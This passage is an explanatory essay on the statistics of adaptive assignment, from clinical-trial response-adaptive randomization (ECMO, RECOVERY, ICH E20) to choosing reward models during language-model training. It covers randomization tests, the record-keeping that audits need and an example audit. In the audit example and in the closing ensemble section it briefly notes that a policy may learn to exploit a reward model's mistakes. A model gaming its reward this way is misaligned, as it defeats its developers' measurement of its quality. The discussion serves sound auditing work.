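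The regression kept false positives near 5% under both rules, although it underestimated the trend, especially under the Gittins-based rule. The last row shows the risk of testing for a trend first and adjusting only if the test is significant. With the Gittins-based rule, that procedure would have left about four in five trials unadjusted, despite a 24-point rise.

These figures depend on a statistical correction. An aggressive rule may drop a treatment after it has failed in each of its first few patients. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite estimate of that treatment's effect, a problem called *separation*. Villar and colleagues used Firth's method, which adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. Without it, the false positive rate under the Gittins-based rule was only 1.4%, a sign that the test had become too conservative. Firth's method doesn't remove the bias from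 adaptation itself, and Villar and colleagues knew of no method that corrected both problems.

Regression also reduced power under the Gittins-based rule. With 150 patients, a true advantage of 40 points and a 16-point trend, regression detected the better treatment in 74% of trials under that rule, compared with more than 99% under equal assignment.

If a changing mix of patients causes the trend, the model can include the patient characteristic that is changing instead of time. In Villar and colleagues' simulations with a growing share of biomarker patients, including the biomarker lowered the Gittins-based rule's false positive rate from about 17% to about 6%. The 6% figure applies to each of the two comparisons with the control, so the chance of at least one false positive in a trial was somewhat higher. This adjustment was possible only because the analysts had measured the characteristic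 that was changing.

The shape of the trend is harder to guess with a selector. A straight line across a whole LASeR run would probably not capture how the loss falls and resets in each iteration. The model could include the batch's position within its iteration and properties of the policy's answers, such as their average length, measured before an evaluator scores them. It would still not account for unmeasured changes in the answers.

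### The randomization test

The *randomization test* doesn't require the analyst to describe the trend. Simon and Simon proved that it controls the type I error rate for a wide class of adaptive rules. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between the arms in the actual trial.
2. Keep the recorded outcomes in their original order, but discard the assignments.
3. Run the assignment rule again from the first patient. After each new assignment, give the rule that patient's recorded outcome, whichever treatment it has just chosen, and let it update the odds.
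4. Calculate the difference between the arms under the new assignments.
5. Repeat the last two steps several hundred times. The *p-value* is the share of reruns in which the difference is at least as large as the actual one.

If the treatments don't differ, each patient would have had the same outcome on any of them, so the recorded outcomes remain valid under the new assignments. Those outcomes already include any trend, so each rerun passes through the same good and bad periods as the original trial. The rule can also favor a treatment that did well early by chance, just as it could in the original trial. The reruns therefore show how large an apparent difference the rule tends to produce under that trend when the treatments are equally good.

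Suppose the two-stage example had 2,000 patients, and the rule assigned 90% of second-stage patients to whichever treatment did better in the first stage, settling ties by coin toss. A conventional test gives A's lead of 9.5 points a p-value well below 0.001. In the randomization test's reruns, one treatment usually gains a small lead by luck in the first stage, receives most of the second-stage patients, and finishes more than 9.5 points ahead. That test's p-value is about 0.8 by a normal approximation, so the lead is no evidence of a difference.

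Simon and Simon checked the method on simulated trials of 50 patients with an extremely steep trend, in which the average outcome rose by ten standard deviations. Under an adaptive rule, a standard rank test gave false positives in 20.5% of trials, and the randomization test did in 5.0%. Villar and colleagues found false-positive rates between 4.4% and 4.8% for the Gittins-based rule, with trends from zero to 24 points.

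The proof requires that, given the earlier outcomes, a patient's outcome not depend on earlier assignments. Improvements in nursing care meet this condition, but it fails if an investigator enrols healthier patients when the odds favour a preferred treatment. Simon and Simon simulated such a violation by making each patient's expected outcome equal to the current probability of receiving the new treatment. The false positive rate rose only to 6.4%, but the dependence was mild, since that probability could shift the expected outcome by at most one standard deviation. A policy in training might depend much more strongly on earlier choices.

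### The cost in power

Villar and colleagues also applied the randomization test to their 150-patient trials of the Gittins-based rule, in which one treatment had a 40-point advantage. The table compares the test's power with that of the conventional test, adjusted to have a 5% false positive rate when there is no trend.

| Rise in success rates | Test that ignores the trend | Randomization test |
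|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 61% |
| 8 points | 90% | 61% |
| 16 points | 95% | 60% |
| 24 points | 98% | 59% |

Without a trend, the randomization test has 20 percentage points less power than the conventional test. Equal assignment would have given 99% power. The gap widens in the lower rows because the trend inflates the figures in the middle column, not because the randomization test loses more power. About 87% of patients in the adaptive trials received the better treatment, but four in ten of those trials would have ended without convincing evidence that it was better.

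Gentler rules lose much less power. Simon and Simon chose treatment effects that equal assignment would detect 90% of the time. With 50 patients and no trend, their adaptive rule and the randomization test had 76% power, or 82% when each treatment's assignment probability was capped at 67%. With 100 patients, power was 85% with or without the cap. A trend of one standard deviation lowered these figures by at most three percentage points.

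Baas, Pin and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control*, found that the choice of test can reverse the ranking of assignment rules. They designed rules whose assignment probabilities could only be 5%, 50% or 95%. These rules often had the highest power under tests that assume constant success rates, but often the lowest under the randomization test. Baas and colleagues suggest that such rules concentrate on a few likely sequences of assignments. The test's reruns of the assignment would then tend to resemble the original trial, making it hard for any result to stand out.

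The extreme case is a deterministic rule such as LinUCB, which makes the same choices in every rerun given the same contexts and scores. Every rerun then shows the same difference between evaluators as the actual run, so the p-value is always 1, however much the evaluators differ. LinUCB in LASeR has one source of chance, its randomly drawn starting vectors, so reruns with new draws could vary somewhat.

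*Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) gives a way to test data from deterministic rules, but it doesn't work under drift. The method shuffles the order of the time steps, which leads the rule to make different choices. Shuffling is valid only if each arm's results have the same distribution throughout and the contexts don't depend on the past. If scores are rising, shuffling mixes early and late batches in an order that could never have occurred. The analyst must then keep the original order, in which a deterministic rule always makes the same choices, so there is again nothing to compare the observed data with.

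### What the test would show about evaluators

The simplest null hypothesis for a training run is that the evaluators are interchangeable, so replacing one with another would change neither the current batch's score nor anything that happens afterwards. In Nair and Janson's formal version for general adaptive data, neither the next context nor the next score depends on which arms the rule has chosen, given the earlier contexts and scores.

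The test can be valid for this hypothesis even though the selector's choices may change the policy. For example, if the pool contains two copies of the length evaluator under different names, training with either copy makes the policy's answers longer in the same way. The recorded scores are therefore correct for any rerun, and Simon and Simon's condition holds. If the evaluators would push the policy in different directions, they aren't interchangeable, so the hypothesis is false and rejecting it is not an error.

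A narrower hypothesis lacks this protection. Suppose two evaluators would give the same score on any given batch, but training with one of them makes later batches easier to learn from. If an analyst tests only for equal immediate scores, the reruns will reuse the later scores from the original training run, even though a different sequence of evaluators could have led to different scores. The test may then reject the hypothesis too often, with no general limit on how often.

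Rejecting the broader hypothesis shows that the choice of evaluator matters, but not which evaluator is more reliable. Suppose a selector that learns from the training loss had randomized its choices between the length evaluator and the fact-checker. The test could easily reject the hypothesis with the length evaluator far ahead, and only trusted labels could show that the fact-checker was more reliable.

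Failing to reject the null hypothesis is also weak evidence that evaluators are interchangeable. If the selector spent most of the run on one evaluator, the test may have had little power to detect a difference.

### Comparing two evaluators from a larger pool

With four evaluators, a rejection doesn't show which of them differ. Nair and Janson's framework allows a test of just two, such as X and Y. The analyst leaves the other evaluators' batches fixed and randomly reassigns X and Y among the batches that either of them judged. The test is valid however the other two evaluators changed the policy, because it doesn't require X and Y to be interchangeable with them.

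Some of the reassigned sequences will be much less likely than others under the selector's rule, so each needs a weight. Let $\hat f_i$ be the product of the selector's probabilities for all the choices in sequence $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the analyst's random reassignment would produce that sequence. If the reassignment method would be the same whichever sequence had actually occurred, the weights and p-value are

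$$w_i = \frac{\hat f_i/q_i}{\sum_j \hat f_j/q_j}, \qquad p = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[S_i \ge S_0]$$

where $S_i$ is the difference between X and Y in sequence $i$, and $S_0$ is the actual difference. Both sums include the actual sequence. Suppose there are four reassigned sequences, all equally likely to arise from the reassignment. The selector's probabilities are in the ratio 3 for the actual sequence to 1, 1, 2 and 3 for the others. If only the last one has a difference as large as the actual one, the p-value is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. Ignoring the weights would give 2/5. A real test would use hundreds of sequences.

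The weights also let an analyst avoid rerunning a compute-intensive selector, because any convenient method can generate the reassignments as long as the probabilities are available. But if a few sequences have nearly all the weight, the test has little power. Nair and Janson therefore look for reassignments that vary a good deal but have similar weights.

The same framework can estimate the size of a difference. If the analyst assumes that one evaluator's scores are higher than another's by a constant $\delta$, they can subtract each candidate value of $\delta$ from the first evaluator's scores and test whether any difference remains. The values that the test doesn't reject form a confidence interval. But this assumption rules out relative drift, and LASeR's ceiling on rescaled scores would also violate it.

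### What published studies seldom measure

Researchers haven't settled on one way to correct for adaptive assignment. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research and biostatistics published between January 2010 and October 2025. Twenty-three adjusted the final analysis for the adaptive assignment, 12 relied mainly on properties of the design, and one used a conventional analysis without a correction.

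For each measure of performance, Song and colleagues counted the studies to which it was relevant and those that reported a numerical evaluation.

| Measure | Studies that evaluated it | Studies to which it was relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 26 | 32 |
| Type I error rate | 23 | 32 |
| Bias of the estimate | 8 | 35 |
| Interval coverage | 5 | 12 |

*Coverage* is how often a confidence interval contains the true value; a 95% interval should do so in 95% of repeated trials. A method can keep false positives at 5% and still give estimates that are too high or intervals that are too narrow when there is a real difference. These errors may matter more than false positives to someone choosing evaluators. A developer deciding whether a slower reward model is worth the extra time needs to know how much better it is, not only that it differs from the alternative.

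The imbalance may partly reflect how Song and colleagues searched, since they required terms related to hypothesis testing and could have missed studies on estimation. The evidence is mostly theory and simulation, and only five of the studies were applied. Since 33 of the 36 concerned clinical trials or dose-response studies, there is little direct evidence on how well these corrections perform in other adaptive systems.

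## What records let an outsider check the selection

Corrections for drift work only if someone saved the right data during the run. For example, weighting requires the probability of each choice, and the randomization test requires the selection rule and every score in order. A selection process is *auditable* if an outsider can use its records to reconstruct each choice of evaluator, rerun the rule that made it, and test a stated claim about it.

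Auditability differs from *transparency*, which means publishing how a method works. If a developer publishes a selector's formula and code but keeps no record of a run, nobody can check the choices made in that run. A company can also keep its method from the public but show an auditor everything in confidence. Auditability is also separate from reliability. Complete records of a run dominated by the length evaluator would let an auditor discover that the labels were poor, but wouldn't improve them.

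### What regulators ask of adaptive trials

A drug company usually runs the trials of its own product and profits from a good result, so regulators want to check how it made each adaptation. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2019, defines an adaptive design as one that allows changes planned in advance and based on data accumulating in the trial. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules, endorsed a draft on the same subject in June 2025 (On Biostatistics, 2025).

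The draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), was not final by mid-2026. The only final guideline the ICH Assembly adopted that June was on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). The FDA's page for E20 (2025) is labeled "Not for implementation." The Assembly planned to meet again in November 2026, so E20's status may have changed since. Until E20 is final, existing regional guidance such as the FDA's remains valid.

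ICH wants a company to specify in its plan, before the trial starts, what may change, when the interim analyses will take place, and what rule it will use to make decisions from the results. Suppose the rule is to continue with the more effective of two doses, but the interim data show similar efficacy and an unexpected safety problem at the higher dose. The committee reviewing the data should still be free to drop that dose, so ICH generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the committee departs from the rule. If a method requires strict adherence to the rule, the company must state this in the protocol.

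Companies often have to simulate an adaptive trial to find its error rates. ICH expects the simulations to estimate type I error, power, bias and interval coverage across the plausible range of conditions, and to compare the design with a simpler one. It suggests that estimating the type I error rate may take 100,000 or more repetitions. At a true rate of 5%, 100,000 repetitions give a standard error of 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the 5,000 that Villar and colleagues used. The company also supplies any custom code and the starting seed so that a reviewer can repeat the simulations. ICH acknowledges that nobody can simulate every set of conditions in which a treatment has no benefit, and it expects extra justification for designs that depend on simulation.

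The people running the trial should not see interim results by treatment group. Investigators who hear that a treatment is doing badly may enrol fewer patients or different ones, and ICH calls the effects "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". An independent group of statisticians therefore prepares the results for an outside committee, and the company normally carries out the committee's recommendations without seeing the results. An adaptation can also reveal them. Under the power-oriented rule, anyone who learns that 56% of the next patients will receive treatment A can work out that A's estimated success rate is about 1.6 times B's. ICH therefore suggests rules that make the same change for a wide range of results, and it lets companies keep the details of a rule in a restricted document.

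After the trial, the company submits its plans and a record of what happened, including the interim results, the decisions that followed, any departures from the rule and the reasons for them, and the committee's minutes. It also reports whether the patients or the results differed notably between stages.

ICH is less strict about early exploratory trials because a later trial usually checks their findings. Describing general principles for adapting, instead of an exact rule, may be enough for these trials.

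### The draft's treatment of time trends

ICH describes time trends as perhaps the most concerning problem with response-adaptive randomization (RAR). Its example has the same error as the two-stage trial, because early patients have a poorer outlook and are also more likely to receive the control. A company that proposes RAR has to explain how it will handle time trends, and ICH says the risk depends on how long the trial will last and how likely care is to change. ICH also warns that a rule based on efficacy alone may leave too few patients on a treatment that is slightly less effective but safer.

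The draft mentions the randomization test as a remedy, with the caution that the trial may have less power than one with fixed odds. It also suggests changing the odds only once or a few times, testing each stage separately, and combining the results with weights chosen before the trial. ICH prescribes no formula, but a standard one for two stages with test statistics $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ is

$$Z = \sqrt{w}\,Z_1 + \sqrt{1-w}\,Z_2$$

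where $w$ is the weight of the first stage. If the treatments are equally good and the groups are reasonably large, each stage's statistic varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the odds in that stage, and so does the combined statistic. Like stratification, this keeps a trend between the stages from creating a false lead. A company that chose $w$ after seeing the results could favour whichever stage suited it.

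ICH discourages deterministic assignment because it carries a high risk of bias and people may predict the next assignment. LinUCB is also deterministic, but predictability matters less in training because usually nobody picks the next batch of prompts to suit the next evaluator.

### Industry's objections and the case for the rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received 22 comments on the draft (Eglovitch, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, 2026). Industry groups welcomed a common standard but objected to the work it would create. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) complains that companies must keep justifying adaptive designs, while fixed designs don't face the same scrutiny. A trial with no interim analysis can keep giving patients a treatment that an early look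 at the data would have shown to be useless. EFPIA also sees little value in simulation reports for well-understood designs, such as those that only allow early stopping.

The Association of Clinical Research Organizations (ACRO) expects that companies will submit the same information in different forms to different regions. It also wants the effort spent comparing designs to be proportionate to the adaptation, partly to help smaller companies.

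ICH asks for the extra work because adaptation creates new ways to reach a wrong conclusion. If a company changes the size of a trial in response to an interim estimate and then analyses the data as if it hadn't, the type I error rate can more than double. Regulators also lacked common expectations about the documents they need for a review, according to the UK regulator's notice, *ICH E20 Public Consultation* (2025). EFPIA's point is fair for early stopping, where statisticians can usually calculate the error rates without simulation, but it is much weaker for RAR, because its error rate depends on trends that nobody knows in advance.

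EFPIA wants ICH to be stricter about the draft's "anticipated" rule, from which a committee may depart. EFPIA says this wording leaves unclear whether a company has specified a design or only a range of options, and that methods that tolerate departures may be so conservative that they lose the efficiency gained by adapting. This matters less for a selector, because a program follows its rule unless someone changes it. ACRO's request for clearer expectations about version control and the auditability of digital systems applies more directly to model training.

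### The records a training run would need

There seems to be no equivalent standard for selecting reward models, so the first two columns of the table are inferred from what the statistical corrections need and how the selectors work. The last column gives the closest requirement in the ICH draft.

| Record | What fails without it | Closest demand in the ICH draft |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule, settings and planned analysis, dated before the run | The developer can pick the rule or test that suits the result | Rule and analysis specified before the trial |
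| Probability of each evaluator at every choice, and random seeds | Weighting and the randomization test become impossible or approximate | Documented seeds, for simulations only |
| Exact version of each evaluator, with its prompt and settings | Two different models can share one name | None |
| Policy checkpoints and the outputs that evaluators judged | Nobody can measure how the policy changed or score its old outputs again | Report on whether patients changed during the trial |
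| Raw and rescaled scores, in order | The ceiling on rescaled scores can hide trends and differences | Interim results behind each decision |
| Every evaluator considered, including those unused or dropped | The leader may be only the luckiest of many | Candidate treatments specified in advance |
| Changes that people made during the run, with times and reasons | A person's decision looks like the selector's | Departures from the plan, with reasons |
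| Labelled sample that the selector and the training team never see | Nothing measures reliability on the policy's outputs | Restricted access to interim results |

To recalculate a LinUCB selector's matrices and reconstruct its choices, an auditor needs the selector's settings, its random starting vectors, and the context and score for each batch. Most of these records are small. One pass through GSM8K produces 420 contexts of 4,096 numbers each, or about 7 megabytes at four bytes per number.

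Checkpoints take far more space. A policy with eight billion parameters occupies about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after every batch would take 6.7 terabytes. Saving the starting policy and then one checkpoint every 50 batches would take 144 gigabytes. The developer can also keep all the policy's outputs, which are only text. Saving just the seed and regenerating the outputs later would be risky, because tiny rounding differences between machines can change one sampled word and then everything after it.

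Restricted access to interim results is harder to carry over from clinical trials. A training team that watches the selector's scores can drop an evaluator, change the exploration setting, or stop the run while an evaluator it favours is ahead. But someone has to watch the scores to notice when training breaks down. A workable substitute is to log every intervention and leave the labelled sample with someone outside the team.

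The sample has to stay hidden because choosing an evaluator by its results on the sample makes those results overstate its accuracy. If four evaluators are equally accurate and any two disagree on a fifth of 600 labelled pairs, the one that scores best will on average look about 1.3 percentage points more accurate than it is. ICH gives the same warning about choosing the best of several treatments at an interim analysis.

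A developer who wants to keep the selection rule private could publish a *hash* of the file before training. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later receives the file in confidence can confirm that it is the original. This would serve the same purpose as ICH's restricted document.

### What LASeR and BayesianRouter publish

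Both papers name the reward models, print the selection and update formulas, and give results for reward models used alone. Nguyen and colleagues also describe how often LASeR chose different models for different kinds of prompt. But neither paper prints the choice, score and selection probability for each batch, which an outsider would need to reconstruct a run. Rerunning the published method couldn't show why the original run favoured a particular model, because the new run would have its own chance results early on.

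The papers also show why researchers should log raw scores. Each describes the selector's score in two inconsistent ways, and someone who programmed the wrong version could get different choices from the same data. The logs would make it easy to tell which version the researchers had run.

Evaluator versions are easier to check. The reward models have public weights, so an outsider can obtain them, but a model's name identifies the exact version only if its publisher never replaces the files. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o judges that compared the finished policies are hosted models, so an outsider may be unable to run the same versions again.

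Neither paper uses a hidden labelled sample. The closest substitute is a comparison of the selector's choices with known preferences, but the policy being trained did not write the answers used in it. The comparison therefore does not show how reliable the chosen reward models were during the run.

These gaps hardly affect the papers' main claims, which are about how good the trained policies are. They matter more to anyone who treats how often a selector uses each evaluator as evidence about the evaluators.

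### An audit of one claim

Suppose a developer says that the selector used evaluator A for 80% of batches because A was more reliable. The run had 420 batches and four evaluators. The selector learned from the training loss and chose among the evaluators at random, with recorded probabilities. All figures in this example are invented. ICH asks drug companies to report whether they followed their rule and whether results differed between stages, which corresponds to the third and fourth checks. The rest of the procedure is an extrapolation.

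1. **Settle what the claim means.** The auditor asks which evaluators A was more reliable than, on which outputs, and by whose judgement. "More reliable" might otherwise mean anything from a leaderboard position to a low training loss. The developer answers that A agreed with human labels on the policy's own outputs more often than the other three did. If the developer wrote this down before the run, the auditor can rule out a definition chosen to fit the result.

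2. **Count the choices.** The log shows that A judged 336 of the 420 batches, so the figure of 80% is correct. The version records could still show that the name covered two models, if A is a hosted evaluator that its provider updated during the run.

3. **Rerun the rule.** Given the recorded contexts, scores and seeds, the program should make every choice again. Suppose it matches the log up to batch 120 and then diverges. The change log shows that a team member reduced exploration at that point. A's share was 50% before the change (60 of 120 batches) and 92% afterwards (276 of 300). The figure of 80% may therefore owe much to a person's decision.

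4. **Look for a time trend.** The auditor recalculates the scores from the raw losses and compares the evaluators within short periods. Suppose every evaluator averaged 0.5 in the first 120 batches and 0.9 after that. Over the whole run A would average 0.83 and the others 0.61, although they were level throughout. Weighting by the recorded probabilities would remove this gap on average. The randomization test is harder to use here, because nobody knows whether the team member would have reduced exploration if another evaluator had been ahead.

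5. **Measure reliability.** Someone outside the team holds 600 labelled pairs of the policy's outputs, drawn evenly from the whole run, and all four evaluators score them. A and B disagree on 120 pairs. The human labels support A on 48 of these and B on 72, so B is four points more accurate, with a standard error of 1.8. That is fairly good evidence against the claim. However, a policy trained mostly on A may have learned to exploit A's mistakes, which would count against A in the later pairs. The auditor can examine the early and late halves separately, but the standard error in each half is about 2.6 points.

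6. **Test the word "because".** Even if A had been the most accurate, its accuracy might not explain why the selector chose it. With four evaluators, the one used most would also be the most accurate a quarter of the time by coincidence. The auditor could reload an early checkpoint and the selector's state at that point, add an evaluator known to be poor, such as the length evaluator, and resume training. If the selector soon favours the newcomer, high usage is no sign of reliability in this setup. Several repeats would be necessary, since one run could turn out that way by luck.

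A chart of how often the selector used each evaluator would not, alone, have let the auditor check the explanation, only the 80%. The labelled sample is the hardest record to replace. People can label the policy's outputs later if the developer kept them. But if the outputs are gone and there are no checkpoints from which to generate similar ones, nobody can measure how reliable A was on them.

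## Whether to adapt at all

Protected shares, corrected analyses and detailed records all take work, and a team could avoid most of it by not adapting. Trialists have argued about whether to adapt since the 1980s, when a tiny trial in newborns damaged the reputation of response-adaptive randomization (RAR).

### The ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) passes a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, so the lungs do less work. In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues reported a trial of ECMO in newborns with severe breathing failure. They expected about 80% of these newborns to die on conventional treatment.

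The trial used the randomized play-the-winner rule, with an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. Proschan and Evans (2020) recount in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* that the first infant received ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2 to 1 in favour of ECMO. The second received conventional treatment and died, which raised the odds to 3 to 1. The next ten all received ECMO and survived. When the trial ended, all 11 infants given ECMO had survived and the only infant given conventional treatment had died.

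The strength of this evidence depends on how we count the possibilities. Suppose the treatments were equally good, so that the second infant would have died and the others survived in any case. The chance that the urn would have given ECMO to all 11 survivors is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac{3}{13}+\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac{1}{26}=\frac{2}{39}\approx 0.051$$

The first term covers the case where the infant who died received conventional treatment, and the second covers the case where that infant also received ECMO. Most standard tests, however, treat the number of patients in each arm as fixed. If we count only the sequences with exactly one infant on conventional treatment, the chance that this infant is the one who dies rises to 0.62. Proschan and Evans report both p-values and point out that fixing the numbers discards evidence, since the ECMO arm grew large because its patients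 survived.

They also note that the one infant on conventional treatment was sicker than the others and might have died on either treatment. Critics and defenders of RAR agree that the urn was too volatile. Robertson and colleagues think it was a mistake to blame a whole family of methods for one bad rule. They attribute the scarcity of RAR trials over the next twenty years largely to the controversy.

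The doubts led to a second trial, in Boston, which assigned infants in equal proportions until one treatment had four deaths and then gave everyone the other. In the first phase, four of ten infants died on conventional treatment and none of nine died on ECMO. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* recounts that James Ware chose an adaptive design for ethical reasons, although a trial with concurrent controls throughout would have given stronger evidence. A British trial of 185 infants settled the question in 1996. About a third of those assigned to ECMO died, compared with almost six in ten of those assigned to conventional treatment.

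The first trial therefore reached the right conclusion and gave only one infant the worse treatment. But it convinced too few doctors, and the two later trials assigned about a hundred more infants to conventional treatment.

### The case against adapting

Proschan and Evans argue that RAR can defeat its purpose by increasing the number of patients who get the worse treatment, even if their share falls, because the trial may need to be larger. A stratified analysis removes the effect of a time trend, but it needs about 2.8 times as many patients with a 9:1 split as with equal groups. In *Outcome-adaptive randomization: Is it useful?*, Korn and Freidlin (2011) simulated a four-armed trial and found that RAR slightly raised the proportion of patients who responded to treatment, but also raised the number who didn't, because the trial needed more people.

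RAR can also favour the worse treatment. *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2014) reports simulations of trials with up to 200 patients and success rates of 25% and 35%. In 14% of trials, Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. Assigning the first 20 patients equally between the treatments reduced this to 8%. Averages hide this risk because the typical trial favours the better treatment.

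Complex adaptive trials can also go wrong through simple data-entry errors. Thall and colleagues describe a sarcoma trial in which the odds of receiving each treatment depended on the patient's medical history. Staff entered the history incorrectly for many patients, which substantially changed the odds in two of the four patient groups. The incorrect odds still favoured the better treatment, but only by luck. An analyst can correct such errors afterwards in a trial with fixed odds, but here they had already affected which drugs patients received.

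Thall and colleagues prefer to give patients equal odds of receiving each treatment, with a few planned checks at which the trial can stop if one treatment is clearly ahead. In the 2014 simulations, this design overestimated a 10-point advantage by 1.7 points, or by 1.9 when success rates rose by 20 points during the trial. Proschan and Evans accept the advice to begin an adaptive trial with a burn-in, a period of equal odds, but they would extend it to the entire trial.

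### The case for adapting

Berry, by contrast, holds that treating patients well inside a trial matters as much as treating later patients well, so the right design depends on how many people have the disease. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, and a large conventional trial may be close to the best design for it. Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder, affects fewer than 50 US newborns a year. Berry considers randomizing those children unethical and would give each new therapy to the available patients until it was clear from the death rate that the therapy was no improvement.

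Robertson and colleagues reply that many of the critics' results come from Thompson sampling and its variants. They simulated other rules under the same success rates of 25% and 35%. In the table, a "large imbalance" means that the worse treatment received more patients than the better one, by over 10% of the trial's total.

| Assignment rule | Large imbalance, 200 patients | Successes, 200 patients | Large imbalance, 654 patients | Successes, 654 patients |
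|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 7% | 60 | 0.5% | 196 |
| Power-oriented rule | 0.3% | 61 | 0% | 199 |
| Thompson sampling | 14% | 65 | 4% | 220 |
| Better treatment for everyone | 0% | 70 | 0% | 229 |

The power-oriented rule avoids the objection about imbalance, but in a trial of 654 patients it produces only three more successes than assigning patients by coin toss. Thompson sampling produces 24 more, but carries the risk that worried Thall and colleagues. The criticisms don't apply to every form of RAR, but the rule that best avoids them here also gives up most of the benefit.

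Whether 24 extra successes are worth a less reliable trial depends on how many patients will be treated after it. Suppose adapting lowers the chance of identifying the better treatment by 10 percentage points, and the wrong choice lowers each later patient's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Adapting then loses an expected 0.01 successes per later patient, so it produces more successes overall only if there are fewer than 2,400 later patients.

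*A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) replies to Korn and Freidlin fifteen years later. Its simulations adjust the size of each trial until it has 80% power, so that treatment failures can be compared fairly. With success rates of 20% and 35%, equal assignment needed 219 patients and had 159 failures. The softened Thompson rule that Korn and Freidlin had tested needed 218 patients and had 152 failures. A rule that gave 57% of patients the better treatment, close to the power-oriented split, needed 210 patients and had 150 failures.

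The last result looks too favourable. The usual variance formula implies that a 57:43 split should reduce the required sample here by about one patient, not nine. Chance in the simulations or a test with too many false positives might explain the difference. With 218 patients, the rule would avoid about three failures instead of nine. These simulations also had no time trend. Giovagnoli, in *Is Response-Adaptive Randomization a “Good Thing” or Not in Clinical Trials?*, considers the arguments so far inconclusive, partly because some of the simulations are unconvincing.

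### What adapting might have done in RECOVERY

RECOVERY, a large British trial of Covid-19 treatments, found in 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients from 25.7% to 22.9%. It randomised patients in a fixed ratio of two on standard care to one on dexamethasone. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* (Sirkis, Jones and Bowden, 2022) simulated what would have happened under adaptive assignment.

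Their adaptive trials assigned the first 2,720 of 6,400 patients equally between treatments. After that, they updated the probability of assignment to each treatment every week, using results from patients who had been in the trial for at least 28 days, and kept it between 10% and 90%. Some versions set separate probabilities for patients on no oxygen, on oxygen and on ventilators, because dexamethasone helped ventilated patients most and seemed not to help those on no oxygen.

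| Assignment | Average deaths among 6,400 patients | Fewer deaths than under the actual 2:1 odds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 2:1, as in RECOVERY | 1,583 | – |
| Fixed 1:1 | 1,556 | 27 |
| Adaptive, same odds for all patients | 1,527–1,528 | 55–56 |
| Adaptive, separate odds by oxygen need | 1,514–1,516 | 67–69 |

Equal assignment alone would have produced about half of the benefit of adapting with the same odds for everyone. Power was between 65% and 68% for the first three designs, so adapting sacrificed little power. In a four-armed version that reserved 40% of patients for standard care, adapting saved about 20 lives among 9,600 patients. It raised the power to detect dexamethasone's benefit from 55% to about 60%, but lowered the power for a weaker drug from 10% to 7% or 8%. These results partly support *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, which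 suggests fixed or restricted odds for two arms and a protected control share when several treatments share a control.

Sirkis and colleagues acknowledge that they left out patient drift, although the patients, the virus and hospital care all changed during the pandemic. This matters because the effect of dexamethasone was small. Under the adaptive rules with the same odds for all patients, about 66% of dexamethasone patients would have entered after the period of equal allocation, compared with 43% of patients on standard care. If death rates on both treatments had fallen by 5 points between the two periods, a simple comparison would have overstated dexamethasone's true benefit of 2.8 points by 1.2 points. The simulated type I error rate of about 5% therefore applies only to steady conditions.

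Speed mattered too. RECOVERY enrolled its first patient nine days after the first draft of its plan, and Sirkis and colleagues concede that adaptive assignment might have delayed the trial. They cite an estimate that the discovery has saved a million lives worldwide, so even a short delay could have caused more deaths outside the trial than adapting would have prevented inside it.

### Which reasons carry over to training

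The ethical case for RAR rests on the welfare of people in the trial, and it is disputed even in clinical trials. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, argues that RAR benefits participants as a group but doesn't do right by each individual. The first patients gain nothing because there are no results yet, and some of the last receive a treatment despite strong evidence against it. Defenders can answer that randomization remains fair while experts still disagree about the treatments, but Sim doubts that this explains why the odds of receiving each treatment should change.

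A batch of training data has no welfare, so neither the argument from patient welfare nor the reply to it applies. A team still has a practical reason to avoid labels from a poor evaluator, because they can do lasting damage to the policy. But a well-labelled batch, unlike a patient's recovery, has no value in itself, so adaptation is worthwhile only if it leads to a better final policy or a lower cost.

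The main objection to RAR is also somewhat weaker here. A misleading trial harms later patients because doctors rely on it. If a team evaluates its finished policy separately and never uses the selector's record as evidence, wrongly favoring one of two similar evaluators may do little harm. The objection is as strong as before if the team uses that record to pick evaluators for its next run.

Unlike trialists, developers can also repeat the entire process with and without adaptation and compare the outcomes. The few such comparisons have given mixed results. LASeR's frozen selector did as well as the one that kept learning, while online learning gave BayesianRouter small gains that may be partly due to chance.

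The danger of data errors carries over fully from adaptive trials to reward model selection. A mistake in calculating the selector's score changes which evaluator trains the policy, just as wrong medical histories changed treatments in the sarcoma trial.

### What combining reward models can and can't fix

A team can avoid choosing between reward models by scoring every answer with all of them and combining the scores in an *ensemble*. With a selector, a policy can learn to exploit whichever model is in use, whereas to exploit an ensemble it generally has to find answers that several models score too highly at once.

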